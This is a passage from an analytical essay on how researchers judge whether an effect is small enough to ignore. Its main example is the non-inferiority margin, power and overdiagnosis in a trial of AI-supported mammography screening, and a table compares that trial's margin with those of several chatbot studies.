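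The researchers set the margin expecting a lighter workload. This went against the European Medicines Agency's advice for drug trials, but the trial did find that the workload was lighter.

In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the trial's main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial enrolled 105,934 women. The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial ruled out an increase of 20% but could not rule out one of 15%. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, since the interval includes 1.

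The trial passed because the AI group did better than the comparison group. The width of the confidence interval depends mainly on the number of interval cancers, which was only about 175. If the two methods had been equally good, the upper bound would typically have been about 1.35, and the trial would have had only about a 22% chance of passing. The researchers had expected at least 80% power with 100,000 women, but 80% power with equally good methods would have required more than 900 interval cancers, or over half a million women.

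Other results support the conclusion that AI did not make screening worse. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

Interval cancers are an imperfect measure of mistakes. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 20% to 30% of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram. The others were harder to see or may have grown since. If interval cancers rose by 20% and all the additional ones had looked highly suspicious, the number of such misses would rise by 67% to 100%. A modest margin for interval cancers as a whole could therefore allow a large increase in avoidable mistakes.

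The researchers also set a safety limit for an early check after 80,000 women had enrolled. Screening with AI had to detect more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women, and it detected 6.1. The limit was loose. Screening without AI detected 5.1 per 1,000, so screening with AI could have detected 40% fewer cancers than that and still met the limit.

Neither threshold covers overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused problems. In the early check, the AI group had 60 detected cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 38 in the other group. Early treatment may have helped some of these women, while others may have been treated unnecessarily. Lång and colleagues identify overdiagnosis as a possible side effect to examine later.

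### How the researchers decided what was small

| Study | Margin set in advance | Grounds for judging the size | Use of scale | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | None in the main analysis | Comparison with advertisements and open persuasion | Concede that the effect could matter in a close election | 0.069 SD, or 3.7 percentage points |
| Fang and colleagues | None in the main analysis | Statistical significance | None in judging the effects | About 0.09 SD for loneliness, between ways of using ChatGPT |
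| Sharma and colleagues | None | Rates per conversation | Multiply the rates by 100 million conversations a day | None, because there is no comparator |
| Gommers and colleagues | 20% more interval cancers | Balance between cancers and workload | None in the stated reason | 18% more interval cancers |

The cancer researchers had the easiest task because their comparator was the existing method, their outcome was a diagnosis that doctors already record, and medical journals expect a non-inferiority trial to state a margin. Nobody has an equally obvious standard for a change in political opinion or loneliness. But Velez and colleagues also registered their analyses before collecting the outcomes and could have included a margin. Instead, they planned to test whether covert persuasion had any effect and whether open persuasion had a larger one.

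In the two chatbot papers that mention the scale of use, the researchers considered it only after they had their results. Velez and colleagues cited it as a reason not to dismiss a small effect, and Sharma and colleagues used it to show that a low rate can produce a large number of cases. Neither group used it to decide how small an effect their study had to rule out.

The margin in the cancer trial also does not account for scale, because the ratio of 1.2 applies equally to one clinic and a whole continent. In a country that screens a million women a year, the margin would allow about 350 additional interval cancers annually. The trial's upper bound leaves about 320 possible, though its best estimate is about 210 fewer.

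Suppose such a country would tolerate only 50 additional interval cancers a year, a margin of 5 per 100,000 women, or an increase of about 3%. If the two methods were equally good, a trial would need about 11 million women in each group to have an 80% chance of passing. That is 22 years of screening for the entire country. The health service would have to decide on weaker evidence, and could reasonably consider that AI had found more cancers and saved radiologists' time. It could also keep counting interval cancers after introducing the system, and bring back the second reading if the rate rose.
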